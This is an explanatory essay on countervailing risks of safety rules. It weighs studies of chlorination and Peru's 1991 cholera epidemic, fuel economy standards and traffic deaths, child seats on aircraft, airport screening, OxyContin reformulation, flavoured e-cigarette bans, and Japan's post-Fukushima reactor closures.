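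Seas and Gotuzzo, two physicians in Lima, report in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks* that transmission stopped in the very few places that could treat and chlorinate their municipal water. Those places may also have had better sewers and clinics, so chlorine may not have been the only cause.

### Why was there so little chlorine?

In early 1991 the American aid agency sent two sanitary engineers to inspect the water systems in the worst-hit areas. Their report, *Cholera in Peru* (Haratani and Hernandez 1991), appeared in May, six months before the *Nature* article, and found that chlorination had been the exception before the epidemic.

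In Chimbote, one of the first cities with cholera, only two of the 15 working wells had chlorination. Like most Peruvian cities, Chimbote had running water for only part of the day. When the pressure drops, pipes can suck in dirty water through leaks and faulty connections, and many of Chimbote's water pipes lay in the same trenches as its sewers.

A small independent system near the city supplied about 10,000 people with muddy river water. It had received a gas chlorinator in 1985, and the machine was in excellent condition, but the system had never used it because it could not afford the chlorine. Of its roughly 2,500 connected households, about 900 regularly paid the monthly charge of 73 US cents. Chlorine might not have helped much anyway, since the engineers thought that water so muddy would need extremely high doses and might still not be safe.

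Peru's health ministry found similar problems in Trujillo and Iquitos, a city in the Amazon region. *The Peruvian cholera epidemic and the role of chlorination* (Salazar-Lindo, Alegre and colleagues, 1993) reports that neither city had properly built, operated or maintained its water system. Contamination from leaks and illegal connections offset any chlorine that was added. In The Christian Science Monitor's May 1991 report *Latin America's Sanitation Crisis*, a source blames the region's economic crisis for leaving no money to maintain such systems. Haratani and Hernandez thought Peru needed to invest at least ten times as much in water and sanitation as it was spending.

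Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant (2005), in *The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru*, used this kind of evidence to rebut the popular account. They analysed the investigations in Trujillo and Iquitos, reviewed the literature and interviewed leading Peruvian infectious disease researchers. They found no decision to stop chlorinating because of by-products. They wrote that chlorination outside Lima had been "limited at best", and they blamed poor sanitation, inadequate treatment and pipes that let sewage mix with drinking water.

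Their explanation fits what the engineers saw in 1991, before anyone had a reason to defend or attack the precautionary principle. It is weaker on Lima. The *Nature* story was about Lima's wells, and the two cities whose investigations they analysed were elsewhere. Researchers on infectious disease also may not have known why a waterworks manager turned off a chlorinator. (Tickner later took up the wider question of how often precaution produces false alarms, with a co-author, in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.)

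Even *Rachel's Folly* gives a similar explanation of waterborne disease. The monograph's overview suggests that the main causes worldwide are poverty, bad plumbing and lack of access to basic chlorination.

### How large was the cancer risk?

Chlorine reacts with organic matter in water, such as plant remains, to form chloroform and related chemicals called *trihalomethanes*. LibreTexts' *Chlorination and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that they are normally present only in parts per billion, but that several are known or suspected carcinogens. At the time of the epidemic, the EPA allowed up to 100 parts per billion in large American water systems.

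Estimates of the cancer risk varied widely. PoolSolutions cites EPA studies from the 1970s that put the added risk at about 1 in 10,000 for someone drinking water at that limit. Down To Earth gives EPA's estimate as around 700 cancers a year in the United States. A review that Reason describes put the number at 10,700 (6,500 rectal and 4,200 bladder cancers).

The rows below scale these estimates to Peru, which had roughly 21.5 million people. The first assumes that the 1 in 10,000 risk is over a 70-year life. The other two assume that Peruvians would get these cancers at the same rate as Americans, which probably overstates the number of cases because Peru's population was younger.

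| Estimate | Cancers a year if all Peru drank chlorinated water |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 31 |
| 700 a year in the United States | 60 |
| 10,700 a year in the United States | 920 |

If chlorination had prevented half of the cholera deaths in 1991, it would have saved about 1,450 people. That is 47 times the lowest estimate of yearly cancers from chlorination by-products, but only about one and a half times the highest. Even with the highest estimate, the benefit is larger than the ratio implies, because some of the cancers would not be fatal and most would come decades later. Cholera would also have killed many times more people without good medical care. But an epidemic like this one does not happen every year, and people drink the by-products every day.

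Chlorine also helps to prevent diseases other than cholera. Brandling-Bennett and colleagues report that in the late 1980s diarrhoea killed at least 130,000 children under five each year in Latin America and the Caribbean. Before the epidemic, Seas and Gotuzzo's institute in Lima admitted 70 to 100 patients a year with complicated typhoid fever. After 1991 the number fell to about a tenth of that, which they credit to better sanitation and hygiene. With these diseases included, chlorination was clearly the safer choice for Peru even if the highest cancer estimate was right.

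The highest estimate may well have been wrong. Reason reports that the studies behind such figures found increases in risk of 10% to 75%, which are hard to tell apart from the effects of chance or other habits. Researchers asked people how much water they had drunk years earlier, and patients who had heard that chlorinated water might cause cancer could have exaggerated the amount. But this weak evidence doesn't show that chlorinated water is safe, and rectal and bladder cancer are common enough that a 10% increase would affect many people.

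A town can also reduce the risks of cancer and cholera together. By-products form when chlorine reacts with organic matter, so a plant that settles and filters out the organic matter first will produce fewer of them. The cleaner water also needs less chlorine, and the chlorine works better. Proper settling tanks would have reduced both risks in the muddy system near Chimbote, which makes them a risk-superior option. Well water usually contains less organic matter than river water, so fear of cancer would have been an especially poor reason to use less chlorine in Lima's wells.

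The 1994 EPA proposal that Fumento attacked relied partly on the same chemistry. It would have ended *pre-disinfection*, which is adding chlorine before the plant has cleaned the water. A plant can stop doing that and still chlorinate the water it sends out. Fumento's more serious objection was that the cost might lead small systems to give up chlorination completely, and money was the obstacle in Peru as well.

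### Did anyone stop chlorinating out of fear?

The best witness for the popular account is Fred Reiff, who worked for PAHO during the epidemic. In *Detractors Continue to Challenge Chlorination as a Safe Water Solution*, Reiff (2010) draws on his own experience to dispute Greenpeace's claim that worries about chlorination by-products had no bearing on the spread of cholera, though he was writing almost twenty years later, apparently for a chlorine-industry website. *The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru* takes the opposing view but accepts that people raised concerns about by-products. It argues that these concerns hid more important obstacles to chlorination.

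Whether these fears could have helped cause the epidemic depends on when officials raised them. An official who cited cancer in 1990 as a reason to turn off a chlorinator could have helped start the epidemic. An official who cited cancer in 1992 as a reason not to install one could only have helped the epidemic continue. Reiff's article is about fighting misinformation during the epidemic, so it is better evidence that these fears helped the epidemic continue than that they helped start it.

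In Lima, the water company responded to the outbreak by raising the dose of chlorine at its main treatment plant and installing chlorinators on all its working wells. Evidently some wells had none when the epidemic began. That is consistent with the *Nature* story, but equally consistent with those wells never having had chlorinators. The company's response shows that by the spring of 1991, fear of cancer was not keeping it from using chlorine.

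The epidemic did not begin in Lima, although officials there would share the blame for the city's cases if they had stopped chlorinating many wells because of EPA's studies. The first reports came from Chancay, 60 km up the coast, and almost at the same time from Chimbote and Piura, which are about 440 and 1,050 km from Lima. Seas and Gotuzzo also describe seven patients with cholera-like symptoms in hospitals along the northern coast in the three months before the epidemic, although nobody tested them for the bacteria. People in Chimbote and Piura drank from local water systems that had little or no chlorine, and most of the wells in Chimbote had no chlorinator.

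Records from Lima's water company could show which wells had chlorine in 1990, who stopped adding it and what reason they gave. They might prove that fear of by-products made the epidemic worse in the capital, but they could not explain how cholera spread through Chimbote, Trujillo and Piura.

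## Have fuel economy standards caused traffic deaths?

Since the 1978 model year, the US Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards have required each carmaker's new cars to reach a minimum average number of miles per gallon (mpg). A company can offset a model that uses more fuel with one that uses less. Congress passed the underlying law in 1975 to save oil, and regulators later cited the climate benefit as well. The countervailing risk is that carmakers will meet the standards by building smaller and lighter cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash.

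The early standards probably made cars more dangerous for the people inside them. Researchers still disagree about whether the standards raised total deaths, because a lighter car does less harm to whatever it hits. Weight plays a small part in the debate over the 2020 and 2026 rules. Officials claim that weakening the standards saves lives, and their estimates depend mostly on how soon people replace old cars and how much they drive.

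### What weight does in a collision

When two cars collide head-on, the lighter one undergoes the larger change in speed:

*Change in speed of car A = closing speed × weight of car B ÷ combined weight*

Suppose each car is traveling at 30 mph, so the closing speed is 60 mph. If the cars weigh the same, each driver's speed changes by 30 mph, whatever that weight is. If one weighs 3,000 pounds and the other 4,000, the lighter car's speed changes by 34 mph and the heavier car's by 26 mph. By a common rule of thumb, a driver's risk of death rises with the fourth power of the change in speed. If the risk is 1% at 30 mph, the pairs compare as follows.

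| Weights in pounds | Risk in the lighter car | Risk in the heavier car | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 4,000 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 3,000 and 4,000 | 1.71% | 0.54% | 2.25% |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 4,000 and 5,000 | 1.52% | 0.62% | 2.15% |
| 3,000 and 5,000 | 2.44% | 0.32% | 2.76% |

Taking 1,000 pounds off one of two 4,000-pound cars raises the sum from 2.00% to 2.25%, and taking 1,000 pounds off the other as well brings it back to 2.00%. If a 5,000-pound pickup that hits a 3,000-pound car loses 1,000 pounds, the sum falls from 2.76% to 2.25%. So a standard that lightens every vehicle equally could leave these crashes no deadlier, while one that lightens only the small cars would make them deadlier.

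Many people die in other kinds of crashes. A heavy car that hits a tree may knock it down, which helps the occupants. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists gain nothing from the weight of the car that hits them. According to figures in TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), they made up 13,435 of the 36,640 people who died on American roads in 2025.

A car's size also affects safety separately from its weight. If a car's front end can crumple three feet instead of two, a driver who hits a wall at 30 mph slows at an average of about 10 times the acceleration of gravity instead of 15. A longer car of the same weight therefore protects its occupants better without putting anyone else in more danger.

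### Did the early standards kill people?

Crandall and Graham made the best-known early estimate in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Automobile Safety* (1989). They used data from 1970 to 1977, before the standards took effect, to estimate how fuel and steel prices affected the average weight of new cars, and predicted that 1989 models would have been about 500 pounds heavier without the standards. They then used national figures for 1947 to 1981 to estimate how weight affected deaths. They calculated that the lost weight raised occupants' risk of death by 14–27%, or 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over the ten years that the 1989 cars would be on the road. A fleet made up of ten such model years would have that many extra deaths every year.

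The weak point is the forecast of what cars would have weighed in 1989 without the standards. The same year, ACEEE, an American group that promotes energy efficiency, objected that the forecast assumes technology had not changed since the 1970s. Carmakers had since learned to build roomy cars with less metal, for example by switching to front-wheel drive. If they would have done this anyway, cars would have become lighter even without the standards, and the standards account for less than 500 pounds of the weight reduction.

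Ahmad and Greene (2005), in *Effect of Fuel Economy on Automobile Safety*, pointed out that the earlier death figures covered only the first four years of regulation. They repeated the national comparison for 1966 to 2002 and found that higher fuel economy was associated with fewer deaths. This is a reason to doubt the earlier result, but it doesn't prove that fuel-efficient cars are safer, because seat-belt use, roads and car design all improved over the same decades, and it is hard to separate their effects from that of fuel economy using a single national series.

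In 2002 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, used a different method. In 1997 Kahane, whose airbag study appears earlier, had used crash records to estimate how many more people die when cars become 100 pounds lighter. The committee applied his results to the weight that vehicles had lost since the mid-1970s, and concluded that the loss had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993, or 3–6% of all road deaths that year. People often quote the whole range as the death toll of the standards, but the committee blamed the standards for only some of these deaths, because fuel prices had also jumped in the 1970s and would have made buyers want smaller cars.

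Two committee members, David Greene (of the 2005 study) and Maryann Keller, dissented. They thought the effect of weight was too uncertain to measure and could have been zero. They worried mainly that small cars differ from large ones in more than weight. Small cars tend to have younger drivers, for instance, and Kahane could only partly correct for that. An earlier expert panel had also declined to endorse Kahane's numbers because of the large uncertainties.

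### Lighter than what?

Later studies looked more closely at the danger that heavy vehicles pose to others. *Pounds that Kill*, a 2014 paper by the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer, used police records of collisions in eight states to compare drivers whose own cars weighed the same. Being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40–50%. Anderson and Auffhammer argued that buyers choose cars that are too heavy because most of the danger falls on other people. They did not measure the standards' effects, but their result predicts fewer deaths if a standard makes the vehicles that do the most damage lighter.

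The early standards did not do that very well. Light trucks, which include pickups, minivans and sport utility vehicles (SUVs), had a separate and easier standard. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Unsafe at Any Speed?*, the economist Paul Godek argued in a 1997 article that the standards set off the boom in light trucks. A family that could no longer find a big station wagon could buy an SUV instead. This put more heavy vehicles on the road with the newly lightened cars, as in the last row of the table above.

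In 2013, Mark Jacobsen, another economist, studied how the mix of vehicles affects total traffic deaths. He estimated how dangerous each of ten vehicle classes was to its own occupants and to others, using government crash tests to separate the effect of the vehicle from that of its drivers' habits. Minivan owners, for example, tend to drive carefully. He found that raising fuel economy by 1 mpg would cause 149 more deaths a year under separate standards for cars and trucks. Under a single standard, the increase would be close to zero, because some people would switch from trucks to cars and so endanger others less.

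Bento, Gillingham and Roth (2017), in *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion*, reached the opposite conclusion about the standards the country actually had, finding that they reduced deaths overall. They estimated how the standards had changed the weight of light, medium and heavy vehicles separately, then used the results in a model of crashes. Vehicles became lighter on average, which prevented more deaths than the wider spread in their weights caused.

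| Study | Whose deaths | What changes because of the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and Graham | Car occupants | Average weight, compared with a forecast from prices | 2,200–3,900 more per model year, over ten years |
| National Research Council | All road users | Average weight since the mid-1970s, only partly due to the standards | 1,300–2,600 more in 1993 |
| Jacobsen | People in all classes of vehicle | Which classes people buy | 149 more a year for each mpg |
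| Bento and colleagues | People in all classes of vehicle | Average weight and spread of weights | Fewer |

Some of this conflict is only apparent, because the researchers measured different things. Crandall and Graham counted deaths among car occupants, which can rise even when total deaths fall. Jacobsen modelled how a future increase in the standards would affect deaths by changing which class of vehicle people buy. Bento and colleagues also included the effect of carmakers making existing models lighter.

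The main disagreement, between Bento and colleagues and the 2002 committee, is over whether a lower average vehicle weight increases or reduces traffic deaths. Cars in the early 1980s were smaller as well as lighter, so some of the deaths in Kahane's 1997 estimate may have come from the loss of crumple space. But the result from Bento and colleagues depends on an estimate of what vehicles would have weighed without the standards, in a period when oil prices rose and fell sharply. Neither total is settled. The studies agree more on the danger of mixing very heavy and very light vehicles.

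### The court case and the move to footprint

In 1989 NHTSA refused to relax the car standard of 27.5 mpg for the next model year and said that keeping it would not harm safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, sued. In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992), a federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the agency. The opinion was written by Judge Stephen Williams, whom Rascoff and Revesz name as the principal advocate of risk-risk analysis among federal judges.

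NHTSA had argued, among other things, that people who wanted a large car could still buy one. Williams replied that a standard which makes large cars scarcer also makes them more expensive, so some people will have to settle for a smaller one. He wrote that the government owes such people "reasonable candor". The court found that NHTSA had not justified its claim that the standard was harmless, though it did not find that the standard had killed anyone. It allowed the agency to keep the standard if it explained itself properly. NHTSA did so, and the same court upheld the new explanation in 1995.

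The lasting answer came from a change in the formula. A vehicle's *footprint* is the area between its four wheels, and since the 2011 model year every car and light truck has had a fuel target that depends on it. NHTSA's *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) sets out the rule, which amounts to:

*Target fuel use per mile = slope × footprint + a constant*

With a slope of 0.0005 gallons per square foot and a constant of 0.005, a car of 50 square feet has to reach about 33 mpg, and a car of 40 square feet has to reach 40 mpg. A carmaker that shrinks a car from 50 to 40 square feet gets a harder target. If it keeps the size and replaces steel with aluminium, the target stays the same, and the full fuel economy gain from the lower weight counts toward meeting it. The formula has a ceiling and a floor, so below a certain size, shrinking a car further doesn't make its target harder.

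The safety effect of making vehicles lighter depends on which vehicles lose weight. In 2012 Kahane estimated the effect of weight separately from that of footprint in newer models. Taking 100 pounds off the lighter cars without changing their size raised deaths by about 1.6%, while taking 100 pounds off the heaviest trucks lowered deaths by about 0.3%. Only the estimate for lighter cars was clearly distinguishable from zero. A carmaker that reduces the weight of its pickups but not its small cars may therefore save both fuel and lives, which would be a risk-superior option.

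But the formula also rewards carmakers for making vehicles bigger. The engineers Kate Whitefoot and Steven Skerlos calculated in 2012 that it could increase average vehicle size by 2% to 32% and reduce the intended fuel economy gain by 1 to 4 mpg. Bigger vehicles give their occupants more crumple space, but if they are also heavier, they put other people in more danger.

### The lives claimed in 2020

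In 2018 the Trump administration proposed to freeze the standards at their 2020 level and said this would prevent about 12,700 deaths over the lives of the vehicles affected. The final rule, which EPA and NHTSA published on 30 April 2020, instead raised the standards by 1.5% a year, and the agencies estimated that it would prevent about 3,300 deaths. The final rule was somewhat stricter than the proposal, but most of the drop in the estimate came from changes to the model. Both estimates combined three effects.

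Weight contributed very little. The agencies assumed, much as Kahane had found, that making small cars lighter increases deaths and making big trucks lighter reduces them, so the two effects largely cancelled out. None of the weight estimates they used was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Slower replacement of old cars mattered far more. Strict standards make new cars more expensive, so people keep older, less safe ones for longer. The logic is reasonable, but the first version of the model projected six million fewer vehicles in the country in 2029 under the weaker standards, even though new cars would be cheaper. Eleven researchers, including Bento, Gillingham and Jacobsen, pointed out in *Science* in 2018 that cheaper cars should make the fleet larger, if they change it at all. Because the projected fleet was smaller, the model also predicted less driving and therefore fewer deaths.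 When EPA staff corrected the model that June, the proposal went from preventing about 150 deaths a year to causing 17. For the final rule, the agencies stopped letting the size of the fleet change the total amount of driving in this way.

The rest came from the *rebound effect*: when a mile costs less, people drive more miles. The agencies assumed a rebound of 20%, twice the figure they had used before. If a standard cuts the fuel cost of a mile by a fifth, a 20% rebound means 4% more driving, and a 10% rebound means 2%. Critics thought the lower figure fitted the evidence better. They also objected to treating these deaths like the others, since people who drive more have chosen to make the extra trips and get something out of them. That is a fair point about the drivers. It does not apply to a pedestrian whom one of them hits. (The agencies did not add a lulling effect.)

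NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Model Years 2024-2026* (2022) replaced part of the 2020 rule with increases of 8%, 8% and 10% in successive years, and a 2024 rule raised the standards further.

### The lives claimed in 2026

The second Trump administration reversed this. On 25 September, NHTSA's administrator signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which lowers the expected average for 2031 from 49.3 to 34.9 mpg, according to the National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute supported the change 34 years after its court victory, with Lewis (2026) arguing for the institute mainly from cost and consumer choice.

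In the press release *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative*, the US Department of Transportation says the rule will save 1,900 lives and prevent more than 300,000 serious injuries "by encouraging new car sales", but does not say over what period. The agency's analysis of the proposal counts safety effects from 2024 to 2050. If the new total covers the same 27 years, the rule would save about 70 lives a year, or 0.2% of current road deaths. The injury figure looks wrong or mislabelled, because it implies nearly 160 serious injuries for each death, whereas there are only about 60 reported injuries of any kind for each death on American roads.

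A saving of 70 lives a year is possible. NHTSA reports that people in new vehicles die or suffer serious injury about half as often per mile as people in vehicles 10 to 20 years old. If the old vehicles have 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and the new ones 0.6, shifting about 0.35% of the country's driving from old to new would save that many lives. But some of the gap reflects the drivers, since owners of old cars are on average younger and less likely to wear seat belts, and a new car would not change that. The more the drivers account for the gap, the more driving would have to shift to save 70 lives.

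It is less certain that weaker standards will increase new car sales. The rule should cut the average price by about $1,290, or 2.6% of a $50,000 car. But the department also expects each vehicle to use over $1,600 more in fuel during its life, according to a Reuters report relayed by the car-news site AutoSpies. If buyers count more than about 80% of that fuel cost when they choose a car, the new models will look like a worse deal than before, and sales could fall. The replacement effect would then lead to more deaths. Economists' estimates of how much buyers consider future fuel costs vary widely, so even the direction of this effect is uncertain.

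The agency also points to the trend in deaths and serious injuries per mile, which fell by 3.3% a year between 1990 and 2010, then stopped falling as the standards rose. Meanwhile, the average age of vehicles rose from 10.6 to 12.6 years. The timing fits the agency's argument, but deaths per mile fell by about a quarter between 1978 and 1985, when the car standard rose from 18 to 27.5 mpg. The 21% jump in deaths per mile that TRIP reports for 2020 had nothing to do with fuel economy. Cars also last longer than they used to, which raises their average age whatever new ones cost.

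NHTSA adds that strict standards have "likely" distracted carmakers from safety, though it does not estimate the effect. The agency can require safety equipment directly, as it did with airbags, so it does not have to rely on carmakers to spend the savings from looser standards on safety.

Some of the 1,900 lives may be saved because people drive less. The same analysis expects weaker standards to reduce traffic congestion and noise, which makes sense only if higher fuel costs discourage some driving. Any lives saved this way would be the result of the rebound effect in reverse. These people would be safer because they could not afford the trip, so the objection from 2020 applies again. Burning more fuel also makes the air dirtier, which takes away an ancillary benefit of the stricter standards.

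Weight could now have the opposite effect from the one Williams worried about. The final rule moves many vehicles from the truck category to the car category starting in 2030. The department says the old categories discouraged carmakers from building hatchbacks, wagons and "smaller footprint vehicles in general", according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*. If the department is right, the change will put more small cars on the road, which could mean more deaths among their occupants, or fewer deaths among everyone else if the small cars replace SUVs.

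The revision also covers model years 2022 to 2026, but carmakers had already designed those cars and built most of them before the rule came out, so that part of it cannot make anyone safer. In July 2025, Congress also cut the fine for missing a standard to zero. NHTSA's analysis compares the new rule with keeping the old standards. If carmakers would have ignored those standards without a fine, relaxing them changes little on the road, and the lives saved and the extra fuel burned will both be smaller than the official figures. California and 25 other states, counties and cities had already sued to overturn the rule when it took effect on 30 November 2026.

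## When do safety rules push people towards something more dangerous?

A substitution effect can arise when a rule makes one activity safer but also more expensive or more tiresome. If the alternative is more dangerous, the people who switch are worse off, even though the people who stay are better off. Whether the rule does net harm depends on how many people switch and on the size of the two risks:

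*Net harm if: share who switch × extra risk of the alternative > share who stay × risk removed*

The extra risk is the danger of the alternative minus the danger of the original activity before the rule. Solving for the share who switch gives the point where the gains and losses cancel out:

*Break-even share = risk removed ÷ (risk removed + extra risk of the alternative)*

Suppose a rule lowers risk by 1 in a million for people who continue the regulated activity but raises it by 9 in a million for people who switch to an alternative. Total risk stays the same if 10% of people switch. If switching raises risk by only 1 in a million, half of them would have to switch for total risk to stay the same.

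### Child seats on aircraft

American airlines let a child under two fly on a parent's lap without a ticket. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning to require a child seat, which would mean buying a ticket for the child. Some families would drive instead.

Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, calculated how many families could switch from flying to driving before a rule requiring child seats on planes caused more deaths than it prevented. About 28 passengers die for every 100 million boardings, and 30% of those deaths happen in crashes that somebody survives, where a child seat might help. They assumed that in those crashes a child in a child seat has half the risk of other passengers, and a child on a lap has 2.5 times the risk of a child in a child seat. On those assumptions, the rule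 would prevent about 0.4 air-crash deaths a year.

They assumed 300 miles of driving in place of each flight, by a sober driver of about 30 whose risk per mile is less than a third of the average. Their inputs imply these risks for a family of three.

| Journey | Deaths per 100 million journeys |
|---|---|
| Flight with the child on a lap | 89 |
| Flight with the child in a seat | 83 |
| 300-mile drive | 198 |

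The seat prevents 6.2 deaths and driving adds 109, so the break-even share of families switching to driving is 6.2 ÷ (6.2 + 109), or 5.4%. It rises to about 13% if the drive is 200 miles, and falls to about 1% if the parents drive no more safely than average.

Nobody has measured how many families would drive instead. The FAA's economists had estimated 20%, which would mean about one extra death a year under Newman and colleagues' other assumptions. In 1995 the agency estimated eight a year, partly because it assumed less careful drivers. In an update, the FAA (2011) estimated a net increase of 72 deaths over ten years. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, objected that the FAA had overestimated how many families would drive. If airlines absorbed the cost of the seats, for example, few parents would have a reason to switch.

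The rule would be poor value even if nobody switched to driving. At $200 per round trip, it would cost about $1.3 billion per death prevented. The FAA also modelled a cheaper policy that lets parents reserve the next seat for free unless the flight is full. This comes close to a risk-superior option, because it gets more children into seats without giving their parents a reason to drive.

### Airport screening after 2001

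After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress ordered airports to screen all checked baggage for explosives by the end of 2002. Because airports started at different times, *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) could compare those that had started screening with those that had not, using a sample of one in ten domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003.

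Screening reduced the number of passengers starting a journey by about 6%. Passengers changing planes at the same airports did not have to go through screening again, and their numbers did not fall, so a local slump in travel is unlikely to explain the drop.

The estimate of road deaths is much weaker. The researchers calculated that screening had prevented 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, with 2.7 boardings each. They then applied a ratio from their earlier study of driving after the attacks, 15 extra road deaths for every million fewer boardings, to get about 129 deaths. They did not observe those deaths, and the ratio comes from a period when many people were afraid to fly. Simon told the Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that they "cannot distinguish at all" between fear and the hassle of security as the reason people drove.

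The ratio also looks too high. At the average death rate that Newman and colleagues used, 15 deaths correspond to a billion miles of driving, or 1,000 miles for each lost boarding. That is 2,700 miles per trip, slightly more than the typical round trip in the ticket data. For the ratio to hold, every lost passenger would have had to drive the whole way in a separate car. Also, 33 of the 50 busiest airports began screening only after 19 November, so the 6% fall cannot apply to the whole quarter.

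The estimate of road deaths caused by airport screening grew as people repeated it. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an essay that gives 500 or more deaths a year, which is roughly the estimate for one quarter multiplied by four. But Blalock and colleagues could not measure the effect beyond early 2003, and they expected passengers to return as screening became more convenient. Screening probably caused some road deaths, but fewer than these figures suggest. None of the figures subtracts the deaths that screening may have prevented by stopping a bomb.

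### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a painkiller that releases an opioid, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who misused it often crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, switched entirely to a version that was hard to crush. This was a company's decision, which the regulator approved, but like a rule, it could have pushed people towards something more dangerous.

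*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states where many people had misused OxyContin with states where few had. Their heroin death rates were nearly identical before the manufacturer reformulated the drug in 2010 to make it harder to abuse. Afterwards, each percentage point by which the reformulation reduced OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Nationwide, this effect could explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Total overdose deaths did not change, because a fall in deaths from other opioids largely offset the rise in heroin deaths.

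Alpert suggested to the American Economic Association that the benefit might come later, if fewer people started misusing the drug. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, looked for this benefit in data up to 2017 and found that the harm had grown. States had 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 in 2017 for each additional standard deviation of OxyContin misuse before 2010. They think rising demand for heroin led dealers to mix in fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, which then spread to cocaine. First-time admissions for heroin treatment also rose more in the states with more misuse.

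*The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited* (Zhang and Guth, 2021) argues that these studies attribute the rise in heroin deaths to the wrong drug. OxyContin accounted for only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, or about 20% after adjusting for strength. Most of the others were generic pills that people could still crush. Sales records show that in cities with high OxyContin misuse, generic pills made up for about 68% of the drop in OxyContin sales. Heroin deaths later rose where generic oxycodone had been common, though the rise was not statistically significant until 2012. Zhang and Guth found that the new pill had no overall effect on opioid or heroin deaths. When they left generic pills out of their analysis, they reproduced the earlier studies' result.

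Powell and Pacula had controlled for painkiller misuse in general, and found that only OxyContin misuse predicted the rise in deaths. That is a partial answer, since that category includes many drugs besides generic oxycodone. There is also direct evidence that some people switched to heroin. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of that group had switched to heroin.

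Both sides agree that people switched drugs, but they dispute which drug people switched to. The harm depends on the answer, because moving from one crushable pill to another adds little danger, while moving to street heroin of unknown strength adds a great deal.

### Flavoured e-cigarettes and smoking

Several American states stopped shops from selling flavoured e-cigarettes in 2019 and 2020, because fruit and sweet flavours attract teenagers. The countervailing risk is that people who would have vaped will smoke instead.

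Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024), in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, analysed surveys of 376,963 people aged 18 to 29. In states that restricted flavoured e-cigarette sales, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2, relative to trends in other states. If these estimates are right, the restrictions do net harm in this age group as long as daily smoking is more than 1.6 times as harmful as daily vaping. Within the margins of error given in a 2026 review, *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes*, the combination most favourable to the restrictions is 5.0 points less vaping and 1.0 point more smoking, which raises the break-even ratio only to five. England's public health agency estimated in 2015 that smoking was about 20 times as harmful as vaping, though researchers cannot yet observe the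 effects of lifelong vaping.

The evidence that e-cigarette flavor bans lead people to switch to smoking is strongest for young adults. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* finds switching most clearly at ages 18 to 20, and HealthDay's *Bans of Flavored E-Cigarettes May Have Shifted Some to Traditional Smoking* (2025) describes a study of four national datasets that found it in some groups. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares six states that had restrictions with states that did not. Among people aged 18 to 24, smoking was 2.7 to 3.7 points above the expected trend in 2021 to 2023. High school students smoked more than expected in 2021, but not clearly so in 2023, and people aged 25 and over showed no sign of extra smoking.

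Smoking among young adults in these states fell from 6.7% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2023, while in the other states it fell from 12.1% to 6.3%. Cheng and colleagues assumed that without restrictions both groups would have fallen by the same number of points, which makes the first group's 2023 rate about three points higher than expected. If both groups would have fallen by the same percentage, the expected rate is 3.5% and the excess is only 0.3 points. Trends before the restrictions did not clearly contradict the researchers' assumption, but a group that starts at 6.7% has much less room to fall than one that starts at 12.1%. Friedman and colleagues also measured the change in points, so the same doubt may apply to their result.

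The newest study found less vaping and no extra smoking under local bans on flavoured tobacco. UC San Diego reports that its researchers used surveys of 2.8 million California students from 2017 to 2022. In places with a ban, 6.2% of students vaped, compared with 7.7% elsewhere, and the largest declines came four years after a ban began. The students were in grades 7, 9 and 11, so most were younger than the people who appear to have switched in the other studies. The bans may therefore protect schoolchildren and also lead some young adults to smoke.

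### Closing nuclear reactors

When a government closes a reactor, the electricity has to come from somewhere else, or people have to use less. Both happened after the Fukushima accident.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more imported fuel. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that electricity prices rose by up to 38% in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power, and that people used less electricity, including for heating. It estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014, in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. That is fewer than the certified deaths among evacuees, but the estimate leaves out most of the country and any deaths from dirtier air.

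The main difficulty is separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the accident. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and those who turned off their heaters for that reason would have been just as cold as those who did it to save money. If some people died this way, the shutdown may still have caused the deaths, but cheaper electricity would not have prevented all of them.

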